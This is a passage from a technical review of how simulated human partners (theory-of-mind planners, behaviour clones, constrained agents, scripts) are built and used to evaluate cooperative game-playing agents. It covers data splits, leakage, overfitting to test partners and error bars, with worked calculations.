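Almost every step involves chance, which ten settings control. The right-hand column gives the values that Knott and colleagues used to create a varied group of partners.

| Setting | What it controls | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Greediness | Probability of choosing a task alone instead of jointly | 0 to 1 |
| Lookahead | Number of tasks that a joint plan covers | 1 to 4 |
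| Attention to partner | Probability of crossing off the task that the other player seems to be doing | 0 to 1 |
| Goal retention | Probability, at each timestep, of keeping the current goal | 0 to 1 |
| Pausing | Probability of doing nothing in a timestep | Within 0.2 of the fitted value, which averaged 0.6 |
| Thinking time | Tendency to wait after finishing part of a task | 0 to 0.4 |
| Compliance | Probability of moving out of the way after bumping into the other player | 0 to 1 |
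| Path teamwork | Probability of allowing for the other player when choosing a path | 0 to 1 |
| Rationality coefficient | How reliably the planner takes the shortest path | 1 to 20 |
| Random action | Probability of an action chosen entirely at random | 0 |

People often miss timesteps in Overcooked-AI because they cannot think or press keys fast enough. Adding such pauses to a planner slows it considerably. If it pauses with probability 0.6, it moves in about two of every five timesteps, so an errand of ten moves takes 25 timesteps on average, not counting thinking time.

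Goal retention determines how readily the planner switches goals. At 0, it chooses a goal again at every timestep and may turn back halfway to the onions. At 1, it always finishes picking up, using or putting down an object before it chooses again. This setting lets the planner stick to a hidden plan, which a clone without memory cannot do.

Compliance matters most in tight spaces. Bottleneck, one of the kitchens Knott and colleagues designed, has a corridor that only one cook can use at a time. If two planners with compliance 0 met there, neither would step back until the rule for stuck players took effect.

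### Mistakes in route-finding

The rationality coefficient, written β here, comes from the Boltzmann rule, a standard way to model people who usually choose well but sometimes do not. The probability of action a is

P(a) = exp(−βcₐ) / Σ_b exp(−βc_b),

where cₐ is the cost of the best route that begins with action a, and the sum runs over all the available actions.

Suppose three actions lead to routes of 4, 5 and 7 steps. With β = 1, their weights are e⁻⁴, e⁻⁵ and e⁻⁷, or about 0.0183, 0.0067 and 0.0009. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

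| β | Route of 4 steps | Route of 5 steps | Route of 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | under 0.001 |
| 20 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The planner makes small mistakes more often than large ones, which seems a reasonable description of people. But the range of β from 1 to 20 contains less variety than it appears to. In this example, any planner with β above 3 takes the shortest route at least 95% of the time, so values spread evenly over the range would produce mostly good navigators.

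The rule also depends only on the differences between costs. Routes of 24, 25 and 27 steps would have the same three probabilities as routes of 4, 5 and 7, although a person would probably find one extra step harder to notice on a longer route.

### Fitting the planner to recorded games

Knott and colleagues collected new recordings through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 28 to 31 games for each of their four kitchens. They then used Metropolis sampling to search for settings that made the people's recorded actions probable.

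The method starts with any settings and calculates their likelihood L, the probability that a planner with those settings would have taken all the recorded actions. It then makes a small random change to the settings and calculates the new likelihood L′. If L′ is higher, the method adopts the new settings. If L′ is lower, it adopts them with probability L′/L and otherwise keeps the old ones. After many repetitions, it has spent most of its steps at settings that explain the recorded actions well.

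Knott and colleagues used the settings with the highest likelihood when they needed a single ToM partner. For a group, they first took a range of settings from the sampler, but the resulting partners were quite similar.

They do not explain why, but the reason may be that the sampler looks for one group of settings that accounts for everybody's play at once. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) reports that Knott and colleagues used roughly 24,000 timesteps per kitchen for cloning. If the sampler were fitting only the pausing probability to 24,000 recorded actions, 60% of them pauses, a change from 0.60 to 0.61 would make the recordings about 150 times less probable. The sampler would accept that change about once in 150 attempts, and would practically never jump to 0.70.

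The result is the same whether every player pauses 60% of the time or half of them pause 40% of the time and the others 80%. The spread of the sampled settings reflects uncertainty about the average player, and it shrinks as the recordings grow, however much the players differ. Fitting each person separately would capture those differences. Knott and colleagues considered this for their clones but could not get enough games from each player. Separate fits might have been easier with a planner, which has only ten numbers to fit.

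Instead, they varied the settings by hand, starting from the fitted values, and played several games with different versions to check that the partners still behaved like people of reasonable skill. Where the fitted pausing probability was 0.6, for example, the new partners could have anything from 0.4 to 0.8, so an errand of ten moves would take between 17 and 50 timesteps on average. They varied five settings from 0 to 1 and concluded that every value produced human-like behaviour.

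The researchers based this conclusion on their own impressions. They do not report comparing the varied partners with the recordings, or asking anyone else to distinguish the partners from people. The hand-made group consists of players that seemed plausible to its designers, and nothing in the procedure ensures that slow or stubborn partners are as common in the group as they are among real players.

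### Sensible play in unfamiliar states

A planner's main advantage is that it can work out what to do in states no one has recorded. If someone has left three dishes on the counter, the planner still lists the open tasks and finds a path. For this reason, Knott and colleagues expected their ToM partners to handle distribution shift much better than clones, and the fitted planners did pass far more of their hand-designed tests. A tester can also make the partner slower or less cooperative by changing one number.

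But the planner can behave sensibly without behaving like a person. In an unrecorded state, it does what its designers think a person would do, and there are no data to correct them. It also cannot do anything that its task list leaves out. If the list did not include passing an onion across the counter, no settings would produce a partner who used the efficient method in Counter Circuit. Yang and colleagues similarly criticise ToM models in general for depending on the designer to add the right assumptions and for requiring a great deal of engineering.

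Knott and colleagues took the idea of a ToM model from *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), which used a driving simulator to study how much harm wrong assumptions do. Later papers cite it as Choudhury et al. because the conference version lists Rohan Choudhury first. A robot car drives in the middle of three lanes, with trucks ahead of it in the middle and right lanes and a human driver behind. The best plan is to move into the left lane in front of the human, who will make room. A robot that does not expect the human to react has to wait for them to pass.

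One version of the robot used a theory of mind, which assumed that the driver was maximizing a weighted sum of features, including forward progress, distance from other cars and staying in lane. The robot learned the weights from examples. This version also assumed that the driver could see the robot's plan in advance, which Swamy and colleagues admit is very strong. Another version used a neural network to predict the driver's movements directly, with no assumptions about goals. The "human" was a program in every experiment, so the researchers could make the theory of mind exactly right, or wrong in ways they chose.

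When the theory was right, the robot using it needed much less data than the one using a neural network, and it could learn from examples collected in advance. The neural network could fail to improve even with plenty of data, unless the examples came from the right situations. The robot using the theory often still drove well when the theory was wrong, and it adapted better than the network to a driver who behaved differently from the one in the training data.

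Swamy and colleagues found that part of this robustness was luck, because the theory's wrong predictions happened to work well with a robot that planned only a short way ahead. The theory's predictions were not necessarily more accurate than the network's. In an earlier version of the task, most wrong predictions led to the correct plan anyway.

The driving study's result is also weaker support for testing with ToM partners than it may seem, because the theory of mind in that study was part of the robot, which used it to predict a person. In the Overcooked study, the theory of mind controls the simulated person. A robot can predict the wrong movement and still choose the right plan, but when a test partner makes a move no human would make, that move changes the game and can change the agent's score.

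### Three fits to the same recordings

Yang and colleagues used a simpler planner as the "ground truth" human throughout a simulated study. The planner always chooses its next task greedily and replans at every timestep. It has only three settings, which are the probability of waiting and two temperatures that control the Boltzmann noise in its choices of task and movement. Higher temperatures lead to more mistakes.

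The planner played with a copy of itself to produce a set of "human" recordings. Yang and colleagues trained clones on these recordings, trained agents with the clones, and then tested the agents with the planner. Because they had the planner itself, they could measure how closely each clone matched it and how well an agent could do if it trained with the planner directly, neither of which is possible with real people.

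They made three versions of the planner, fitting each to a different feature of the recordings from Knott and colleagues.

| Version | Fitted to match | Task noise | Movement noise | Probability of waiting | Loss on human actions | Fraction of human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₀ | Time spent waiting | None | None | 0.50 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| H₁ | Individual actions | 0.072 | 0.286 | 0.45 | 1.81 | 0.32 |
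| H₂ | Reward | 0.070 | 0.249 | 0.04 | 3.19 | 0.81 |

The three versions play very differently. H₂ comes closest to the human score, but it reaches that score with unrealistic behavior. It makes more mistakes than H₀ and waits in only 4% of timesteps, whereas people in the recordings waited in roughly 40% to 65%. H₁ was meant to predict individual actions best, yet its loss is higher than H₀'s. The search could have arrived at H₀'s settings by turning off both kinds of noise, so it apparently did not find the best fit.

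None of the three predicts people's individual actions well. Random guessing has a loss of 1.79, slightly better than H₁'s. If people waited half the time, a program that ignored the state of the kitchen and always gave waiting a probability of 0.5 and every other action 0.1 would have a loss of about 1.50, better than all three. A planner can therefore match people's pace or score and still predict their individual moves poorly.

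Yang and colleagues used H₀ for their main results, which may have favoured the method they were testing. That method starts a clone from the weights of a near-optimal self-play agent, on the theory that people are closer to optimal than to random. H₀ fits that theory because it is a competent planner that stands still half the time. They reply that H₀ scores far below optimal and that the other two versions gave similar results in preliminary experiments. Those similar results reduce the concern somewhat, but all three versions use the same greedy planner.

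### Limits on seeing and reacting

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) specify only the partner's limits, and the partner learns whatever strategy works best within them through reinforcement learning. The game is a version of Lunar Lander in which one player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone.

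The game runs at 50 frames a second. Each partner sees it after a delay that averages 80 to 110 milliseconds, and its key presses take effect after another 60 to 80. After an action, it needs 120 to 150 milliseconds to recover before it can start another, and it must hold every press for at least 80 milliseconds. Like human reaction times, the delays vary during play and are occasionally long. Simmons and colleagues draw each partner's averages at random from the ranges above.

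The partner also misses small changes. According to Weber's law, people notice a change only when it exceeds a certain proportion of the original value. Simmons and colleagues use 7% to 11% for speed and base the limits for tilt on a range of 4.5% to 8%. Because the law breaks down at very low speeds, they add a minimum. A partner with a limit of 9% that last registered a speed of 1.0 notices a change of 0.09. At a speed of 0.1, 9% is only 0.009, but the minimum requires a change of 0.02. Gradual changes add up until the partner notices them.

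All these figures come from earlier research on perception and movement, so building the partners requires no recordings of the game. Simmons and colleagues did use human play to check them. Twenty people from their department and its circle of colleagues, all new to the game, each made ten solo flights, and 45 constrained and 45 unconstrained agents flew the same scenarios. The researchers measured 22 features of each player's style and compared the groups by energy distance,

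E(X, Y) = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where X and X′ are random players from one group and Y and Y′ are random players from the other. The formula takes the typical difference between groups and subtracts the variation within each, so it equals zero only if the groups have the same distribution.

The distance from the human players was 4.12 for the constrained agents and 7.41 for the unconstrained agents. Two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average. The limits made the agents considerably more human-like, but the constrained agents were still easy to distinguish from people. With only 20 participants, the finding that the constrained agents were closer to people is more certain than the exact distances.

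The limits brought some of the agents' habits closer to people's, but not others. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, constrained agents 1.62 times and unconstrained agents 6.12 times. But people took an average of 286 milliseconds to start correcting a tilt, while unconstrained agents took 146 and constrained agents 131. Constrained agents may react this quickly because they still receive an exact reading of how fast the craft is rotating and can use it to work out the tilt. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the design. People may also choose to wait before correcting, in which case limits on reaction time would not reproduce the delay.

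The constrained agents also varied too little in some respects. The standard deviation in how long players held the main engine was 171 milliseconds among people and 49 among constrained agents. The comparison also does not show whether the agents resemble people when working with a partner, since everyone in it flew alone.

### Simple scripts

Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, use much simpler test partners. Their method has a large language model write a varied set of training partners as computer code. To test the resulting agents, they specified four fixed scripts for each game in advance, without a language model, and never showed the scripts to the models that wrote the training partners. In Overcooked, the scripts are:

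- Fill only, which fetches onions and loads the pot.
- Fill & Start, which loads the pot and starts it cooking but never serves.
- Fetch & Serve, which only fetches a dish and delivers soup.
- Wait & Serve, which waits at the pot until the soup is ready and then serves it.

Each script does part of the work and leaves the rest to the agent, so a failure is easy to interpret. In this version of the game, players earn points for completing parts of the job as well as for deliveries. An agent trained with a group of self-play partners averaged 242 points with Fill & Start but zero with each of the two serving scripts. Its training partners had mostly fetched the onions, so it had rarely needed to fetch them itself, and the pot stayed empty when its partner only served.

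A ToM partner would be less useful for isolating this fault, because it would eventually fetch the onions. Almost any person would too, so an agent's performance with a script is weak evidence of how well it would do with people. The scripts do not model human limits and are not based on human data. Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that their results still need a study with human participants.

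Four scripts may also test fewer than four skills. Teiletche and colleagues compared five training methods, whose average scores were 53, 0, 0, 2 and 141 with Fetch & Serve, and 53, 0, 0, 2 and 112 with Wait & Serve. Both scripts leave the agent to load the pot and start it, so an agent that cannot do this fails with both.

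## Keeping test partners separate from training partners

Teiletche and colleagues could keep their test scripts separate simply by not showing them to the models that wrote the training partners. Separation takes more care when both kinds of partner come from the same recordings or the same planner. Information about a test partner can reach the agent during training, or developers who are still deciding how to train it. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, and it tends to make the test score too high.

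| What the two sides share | What can go wrong | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded games | The agent practises with an imitation of the same games that the test partner imitates | Divide whole games before doing anything else with them |
| People | The agent learns a player's habits and meets them again in the test | Keep all of a person's games on one side |
| Random seeds | Clones with the same data and seed are the same program | Use different data as well as different seeds |
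| Planner settings | A test planner plays almost exactly like a training planner | Compare how the planners act, and replace near-duplicates |
| Training algorithm | Partners on both sides have habits that come from the algorithm | Add test partners made by other methods |
| Kitchen layout | The agent memorises routes that are useless elsewhere | Test in kitchens that the agent never trained in |
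| Choices made after seeing the test score | Developers keep whatever suits the test partner | Make those choices with a third set of partners |

### Dividing the recorded games

Carroll and colleagues divided their games between BC and H_Proxy before cutting them into single-player records. The order matters because both cooks in a game go through the same sequence of situations. If the researchers had cut the games first, BC could have learned from one cook and H_Proxy from the other cook in the same game. An agent practising with BC would then have been preparing for that pair's way of sharing the work.

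The researchers do not say whether they held out whole games or single timesteps to check each clone's predictions. Successive states are often nearly identical, so if they held out single timesteps, the clone would have learned from the moves just before and after. This would make the clone look better than it was, though it would not affect the agent's score.

A random division of so few games can also put the better players on one side. Suppose that scores in a kitchen have a standard deviation of 40 points and each side gets eight of 16 games. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of 40 × √(1/8 + 1/8), or 20 points. In about a third of divisions, the averages would differ by more than 20 points, the value of one soup. Knott and colleagues avoided this by dividing their games at random while requiring both groups to have a similar average reward. A small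 drawback is that this makes the two groups more alike than two separately recruited groups would be.

Carroll and colleagues scored each clone when paired with a copy of itself and used these scores to choose a slightly stronger clone as H_Proxy, so the choice did not directly favour any of the agents under test.

Zhang and colleagues used the same public recordings but put 70% of the games on the training side and 30% on the test side. The last column is the number of test games multiplied by two players and about 1,200 timesteps.

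| Layout | Training games | Test games | Examples for the test clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 14 | 5 | 12,000 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 14 | 5 | 12,000 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 5 | 12,000 |
| Forced Coordination | 9 | 3 | 7,200 |
| Counter Circuit | 13 | 5 | 12,000 |

In four of the five kitchens, the totals are two or three games higher than Carroll and colleagues reported, so the two teams probably filtered the recordings differently.

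H_Proxy had roughly 15,000 examples per kitchen in 2019, so the new test clones had somewhat less data in most kitchens and about half as much in Forced Coordination. The number of people is a bigger concern, because five games have at most ten players and three games have at most six. If a feature of play has a standard deviation of s across pairs, its average over n pairs has a standard error of s/√n, which is 0.35s for eight pairs, 0.45s for five and 0.58s for three. A Forced Coordination game that just met the 2019 cut-off of 160 points contained eight deliveries, so three such games would give a clone only 24 deliveries to learn from.

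### Whether the same people appear on both sides

The three Overcooked teams all describe splitting games between training and test sets, and none mentions splitting players. Splitting a kitchen's games also splits the players if each pair played that kitchen only once, but a pair that played it twice could appear in both sets. The published descriptions do not rule this out.

The same people very probably appear in the recordings from more than one kitchen. In their user study, Carroll and colleagues had each participant play all five kitchens "in the same order that was used when collecting human-human data", which implies that the people in the recordings also moved from one kitchen to the next. This overlap did little harm in 2019 because each kitchen had its own clones and its own agents. But an agent trained on human games from all five kitchens could practise with an imitation of someone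 in Cramped Room and then be tested with an imitation of the same person in Counter Circuit. To prevent that, researchers would have to assign all of each person's games to either training or testing.

Dizdarević and colleagues also set aside games, and do not mention setting aside players. All their games come from one website, so its regular players probably appear in every part of the data. Their test set therefore measures how well a model predicts new games by this community, which may be easier than predicting how a newcomer plays.

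Separation is simpler in a study with real participants. Liang and colleagues recruited people who had not contributed to the training data.

### Seeds, settings and shared designs

Two clones trained on the same games from different random seeds still imitate the same people. Knott and colleagues trained 20 clones this way as training partners and considered them much less varied than their theory-of-mind (ToM) partners. Holding out one of the 20 would have made a weak test, and they instead trained their ten test clones on a separate group of games.

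They also tested with ten ToM partners, whose settings they chose by hand. When they chose ToM training partners by hand, they made sure that none overlapped with the test partners. They drew the settings of another 20 training partners at random from all legal values, and they do not mention ruling out overlap for this set.

An accidental near-duplicate was still unlikely. Here, two planners match if they have the same lookahead (one of four values) and each of their other nine settings differs by at most a tenth of its legal range. If the draws were uniform and independent, the probability that a given pair matches is at most 0.2⁹ × 0.25, or about one in eight million. With 20 training partners and ten test partners there are 200 pairs, so the probability of any match is at most about one in 39,000.

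Settings are a poor guide to likeness, though. Planners with rationality coefficients of 8 and 20 have very different settings but nearly always take the same path. A better check would give both planners the same situations and compare the probabilities of their actions. One suitable measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½ [H(p) + H(q)],

where p and q are the two partners' action probabilities, m is their average, and H(p) = −Σₐ p(a) ln p(a) measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when the partners behave identically. If one partner interacts with probability 0.6 and otherwise waits, and the other interacts with probability 0.4 and otherwise waits, it is 0.02. If one always interacts and the other always waits, it is 0.69.

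Zhang and colleagues used this measure to check the variety within groups of training partners. One group of eight had an average divergence of 0.200 in Forced Coordination, but its two most similar members differed by only 0.005. Researchers could use the same calculation to find the training partner closest to each test partner, but none of the three Overcooked teams reports doing so.

Test partners can differ from training partners in every setting and still be of the same types. The test group used by Knott and colleagues was half clones and half ToM planners, none of which had been used in training. Agents that trained with the same mixture of types earned significantly more with the test group than agents that trained only with clones, although the two did about equally well on the hand-designed tests. The whole gain came from one kitchen, Bottleneck. The researchers think the most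 likely reason for the gain is that the test group was also a mixture.

In the 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues, BC and H_Proxy had the same inputs, the same network size and the same rule for getting unstuck, which was to make a random move after being blocked for three timesteps. An agent trained with BC could learn to wait for that move. This would work equally well with H_Proxy, although no person follows such a rule. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that BC is probably closer to H_Proxy than to a real human.

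One safeguard is to include test partners made by another method. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) create varied training partners by penalising them for entering chosen states, which forces them to find other ways of doing the task. The paper reports separate cross-play scores for partners from other runs of the same method and partners trained by different methods.

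Recordings can also influence training without a clone. Knott and colleagues fitted their planner to human games and started some agents' training games from situations in those games. They do not say whether the human games came only from the training group. If they came from both groups, those agents may have practised in situations from which the test clones had learned. Any overlap does not seem to have helped, since starting from recorded situations left the reward with test partners unchanged for agents trained with clones and lowered it for agents trained with ToM partners. A strict protocol would still use only the training games to fit the planner and choose starting situations.

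### Unfamiliar kitchens

Zhang and colleagues kept the five original layouts out of their own agent's training, but five of the methods they compared it with were trained on each of those layouts separately. This gave those five methods an advantage, but the new agent still had the highest average score. The five methods did very badly in 100 generated kitchens that no agent had trained in.

The scores in those 100 kitchens come from cross-play between AI agents. Nobody has recorded people playing there, so there is no human data for training a behavior-cloned partner. A theory-of-mind planner would be easier to move to a new kitchen than a cloned model.

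Knott and colleagues had developed their hand-designed tests on the original kitchen layouts, so their approach might have suited those layouts especially well. To guard against this, they designed four new layouts, recorded people playing in them, and ran their main experiments there.

### Choices made after seeing the score

Developers can overfit to a test partner even if the agent never trains with it, because they may choose the version of the agent that scores best with that partner. Suppose a team makes 20 versions that would all do equally well with people in general. Each suits H_Proxy a little better or worse, with a standard deviation of five points, so the best of the 20 will score about nine points above the average with H_Proxy. That version really is better with H_Proxy, so more games with H_Proxy will not show that the advantage is not general. The team can find that out only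 by testing with a new partner.

Researchers often make choices like this without intending to exploit anything. Carroll and colleagues improved their agents' training settings after seeing the results of both the simulations and the user study. They then updated the simulation scores but did not repeat the user study. The two sets of published scores therefore come from slightly different agents, and the agents in the simulations had an extra round of tuning. Carroll and colleagues disclose this but do not say which scores guided the changes.

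Kang and colleagues tuned their own method for each environment and followed the official implementations of the other methods. If the tuning used the same kind of cross-play score that they reported, it gave their method an advantage. Giving every method the same number of tuning trials would remove that advantage, but all the scores could still be too high.

Some decisions do not require a test partner. Knott and colleagues stopped training once the training reward had failed to improve for five million timesteps, so they did not use test partners to decide when to stop. For decisions that do depend on how well an agent works with unfamiliar partners, a team can keep a separate group of development partners and use them as often as it likes, provided that it reports the agent's score with a different group.

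### Test partners on a server

A published test partner is protected only by the honesty and care of the people who download it. The Hanabi challenge of Dizdarević and colleagues also has technical protections. Each team that registers receives a private key that works for only one run of 1,000 games. The server sends the agent only what a player at the table could see, so the agent cannot look at its own cards. After the run, the team gets limited access to a set of unpublished human games, whose moves its agent can try to predict. The results then appear on a public leaderboard.

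Keeping the proxies on a server stops entrants from training with them. Pre-registration requires a team to commit to an evaluation before it knows the score, so it cannot run 20 versions and report only the best.

The limit on games restricts how much a team can learn from the test. A typical two-player game has about 66 moves, half of them by the proxy, so an entrant sees around 33,000 proxy moves in 1,000 games. That is over a quarter of the roughly 122,000 human moves in the two-player games released to entrants. A team that recorded its run could use those moves to train a second entry, so the limit is less effective if teams can keep registering.

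The training data are less well separated than the proxies, because entrants received some of the games used to train the proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues set aside 858 two-player and 221 three-player games for validation, and the same numbers for testing. They trained the proxies on the rest. They then released the validation games to entrants, along with 1,000 two-player and 1,000 three-player games sampled from the proxies' training data.

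| | Released games | Also in the proxies' training data | Share of the proxies' training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 1,858 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Three players | 1,221 | 1,000 | 2.2% |

(In their main text, they describe the proxies as trained on the entire dataset. The table follows their more detailed account of the split.)

The proxies were also trained on the released games, so strictly speaking they are not held out from an agent that trains on those games. The practical effect is probably small, because entrants are meant to learn the community's conventions from these games, and the proxies would have learned the same conventions from the other 98% or 99% of their data. Still, leaving the released games out would have made the separation complete while removing only 1% or 2% of the proxies' training data.

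### Comparing methods with and without human data

An agent trained with a clone can have two advantages over a self-play agent when both are tested with another clone. It may have learned more about how people play and more about how clones play. Carroll and colleagues wanted to measure the first advantage, but a score with H_Proxy includes both.

Liang and colleagues consider the second advantage serious enough to exclude such agents from this test. They use a human proxy to compare methods trained with simulated populations, but they use only real people to assess methods trained on human games, because an agent trained with a clone can "easily exploit this metric". A less drastic option would be to test every agent with a ToM planner as well. If the clone-trained agent's lead disappeared with the planner, the lead could plausibly have come from knowledge of clones, though the planner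 might also be a poor model of people.

Human data gave no automatic advantage in Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues list both kinds of method on one leaderboard:

| Method, two-player games | Human games used | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, which is designed to avoid arbitrary conventions | None | 21.04 |
| Reinforcement learning with a clone as the partner | Released games | 19.41 |
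| The proxies' own training method | Released games | 12.76 |
| Cloning alone | Released games | 2.12 |

The third method has the same design as the test partners but still did much worse than off-belief learning. The released games are such a small part of the full dataset that a clone trained on them plays badly, which weakens the methods that build on it. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent with a clone trained on the full dataset, it averaged 22.59. They mark that score as a reference that is exempt from the challenge's limits.

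Large language models make it harder to tell which methods use human data. DeepSeek-R1, which had no special training for Hanabi, averaged 5.43 points with the two-player proxies when given only a description of the game, and 9.91 when also given a description of the H-group conventions. (Each figure comes from 100 games instead of 1,000.) Those conventions are publicly documented, so a language model's training data may include them. A tester who cannot inspect that data cannot confirm that the model had no prior exposure to the way the proxies play.

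If no method in a comparison uses human games, there is no need to split the games between training and test partners. This was the case for Zhang and colleagues, as far as their descriptions show. They trained their human proxy on three to five of the 12 to 19 games in each kitchen, but they could have used all of them without making the proxy any more familiar to the agents. But nobody could later use that proxy to test a method that learns from the same recordings.

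### One small dataset since 2019

Carroll and colleagues kept recordings of 76 games. If each pair went through the five kitchens once, as few as 17 pairs could have played these games. Knott and colleagues used the public recordings and clones for preliminary experiments. Zhang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues were still building human proxies from the recordings in 2026.

The field as a whole may overfit to shared test partners even if every team follows its own rules and nobody looks at the test data. Researchers read each other's results, build on the methods that scored well and drop the others. After several years, the surviving methods may score well partly because they suit the habits of a few dozen paid participants who played in 2019.

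Different splits cause a more direct problem when they let training and test partners learn from the same games. Suppose a team downloads a clone trained on a random eight of 16 games and uses it as a training partner. The team then makes its own random split and trains a test clone on five of the 16. On average, 2.5 of those five will be games the downloaded clone was trained on. The probability of no overlap is 56/4,368, or about 1.3%. To avoid this, researchers who release a clone need to list the games it was trained on, and later teams need to use the same split.

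Rotating the held-out games would make better use of a small dataset. In the simplest version, BC and H_Proxy swap roles. The researchers train a second agent with H_Proxy, test it with BC, and average the two agents' scores. Carroll and colleagues had already trained an agent with H_Proxy for another purpose, so getting the second score would have taken almost no extra work. The two scores would not have been directly comparable, because they had deliberately chosen a stronger clone as H_Proxy.

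With four groups of games, each group would supply the test clone once while the other three supplied the training partner. Unlike a single fixed split, the spread of the four scores would show how much the result depends on who is in the test group. But the researchers would have to train every agent four times, and they would have no untouched games left at the end, because every game would have contributed to a score they had seen. Rotating the groups therefore does not replace new recordings, such as the 118 games Knott and colleagues kept from their four new kitchens.

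### A worked split of 16 games

Suppose that eight pairs of people each played one kitchen twice, which gives 16 games of about 1,200 timesteps.

In a leaky procedure, the researchers split the 16 games into 32 single-player records, shuffle them, and assign 16 to training and 16 to testing. The two records from a game are separated with probability 16/31, so about eight of the games end up in both sets. The researchers train a clone on each set and start the agent's practice games from situations in all 16 games. They then try 20 versions of the agent with the test clone and publish the best score.

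Randomly assigning whole games would fix only the first mistake. A pair's two games would still be split between training and test with probability 8/15, so about four of the eight pairs would appear in both.

A clean procedure keeps each pair together:

1. List who played in each game. If people changed partners, treat everyone connected by a shared game as one group.
2. Assign four pairs to training, one to development and three to testing. Draw the assignment at random, and draw again if the average scores are far apart. Publish the list before training any agents.
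3. Cut the games into single-player records. Training gets 16 records and about 19,200 examples, development gets four records and 4,800 examples, and testing gets 12 records and 14,400 examples.
4. Train a clone on each part, with different seeds. Take starting situations and planner settings only from the training games.
5. Use the development clone to choose between versions of the agent and to decide when to stop training.
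6. Fix the agent, run it once with the test clone and report the score, whatever it is.
7. If the agent changes after that, treat the test clone as a development partner and record new people for the next test.

The weakest part of this plan is the development clone, which imitates only two people. A theory-of-mind planner with hand-chosen settings could replace it and would need no recordings. That pair's recordings could then go to the test clone, which would learn from four pairs instead of three.

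## Computing and reading the held-out score

After an agent has played with the held-out partners, researchers usually reduce the results to one number. Knott and colleagues call this number the validation reward, which is the average reward an agent earns with a set of held-out partner models. Their set contained ten clones and ten theory-of-mind (ToM) planners.

### One number from many games

For M held-out partners, with P⁽ᵐ⁾ as the mth, the validation reward of an agent A is

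V(A) = (1/M) Σₘ ½ [J(A₁, P₂⁽ᵐ⁾) + J(P₁⁽ᵐ⁾, A₂)],

where J is the expected return of a pair and the subscripts mark the two player positions, as in the cross-play formula. Nobody can calculate J exactly for a game like Overcooked, so researchers estimate each J from the average score of K games. The whole test takes 2MK games. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, used 12 partners, both positions and five games for each combination, or 120 games.

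Averaging over games reduces the effect of luck, but it also hides how the scores vary. An average of 100 points in Overcooked could mean five soups in every game, or ten soups in half the games and none in the others because the players got stuck.

Averaging over starting positions keeps an agent from benefiting from an easier one. This matters most in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where the two cooks have different jobs. Carroll and colleagues plotted the positions separately. They think reinforcement learning worked poorly in one position in Asymmetric Advantages, where the agent trained with a clone left most of the hard work to its partner. A combined score would have averaged this result with the better one from the other position.

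Averaging over partners reduces the influence of any one partner's quirks, but it can hide an agent's failure with a whole type of partner. With equal numbers of clones and planners, an agent that averages 150 points with the clones and 50 with the planners has the same validation reward as one that averages 100 with both. The tester also has to choose the weights, equal or not, since nobody knows what mixture of clones and planners would best represent people.

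Other measurements can help explain a low score. Kang and colleagues count blocked movements per delivery, which shows how much the players get in each other's way.

### What the error bars cover

A validation reward would change if the researchers ran more games, trained the agent again from another random seed, or built different partners. If these sources of variation are independent, the standard error of the score is roughly

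SE = √(σ²_agent/S + σ²_partner/M + σ²_game/G),

where S is the number of separately trained agents, M the number of independent partners and G the total number of games. Each σ is the standard deviation from that source alone. Suppose that σ is 15 points for agents, 20 for partners and 40 for games (invented figures).

| Agents | Partners | Games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 500 | 21.2 |
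| 5 | 1 | 5,000 | 21.1 |
| 20 | 1 | 500 | 20.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 500 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 500 | 9.4 |

With a single partner, nearly all the uncertainty in the score comes from the choice of partner, so running ten times as many games barely reduces it. Carroll and colleagues used one H_Proxy per kitchen and calculated their standard errors across five training seeds. Their error bars therefore show how much the score might change if they retrained the agent, but not if they used another H_Proxy. With only five seeds, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors in each direction, instead of the usual two. Zhang and colleagues likewise use one held-out clone per kitchen, so their scores cannot show how much the results depend on that clone.

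Comparisons between agents are more precise than this suggests if all the agents play with the same partners. A slow partner lowers every agent's score, and subtracting one score from another cancels this effect. A partner's tendency to suit one agent better than another does not cancel out.

Small differences in score may be due to chance. In one of the four kitchens used by Yang, Jeong and colleagues, their method averaged 249.0 points and the next best 165.5, with standard errors of 12.2 and 10.6. If the errors are independent, the lead of 83.5 points is about five times its own standard error. In another kitchen, their method also scored highest, but only by 25.4 to 24.0, with standard errors of 8.9 and 4.3. That lead of 1.4 points has a standard error of about 10, so it is no evidence that either method is better.

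### Ten clones of the same games

The standard error formula uses the number of independent partners, but the ten clones in Knott and colleagues' test set differed only in their random seeds.

Suppose an agent earns 160 points with people who circle a kitchen clockwise and 80 with people who go anticlockwise. If the two kinds of people are equally common, the agent's true average is 120. A researcher records eight pairs, and six of them go clockwise. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 29% of the time. The researcher trains ten clones on all eight pairs, and each clone goes clockwise in about three-quarters of its games. The agent therefore averages about 140 with every clone, varying by a few points with the random seed.

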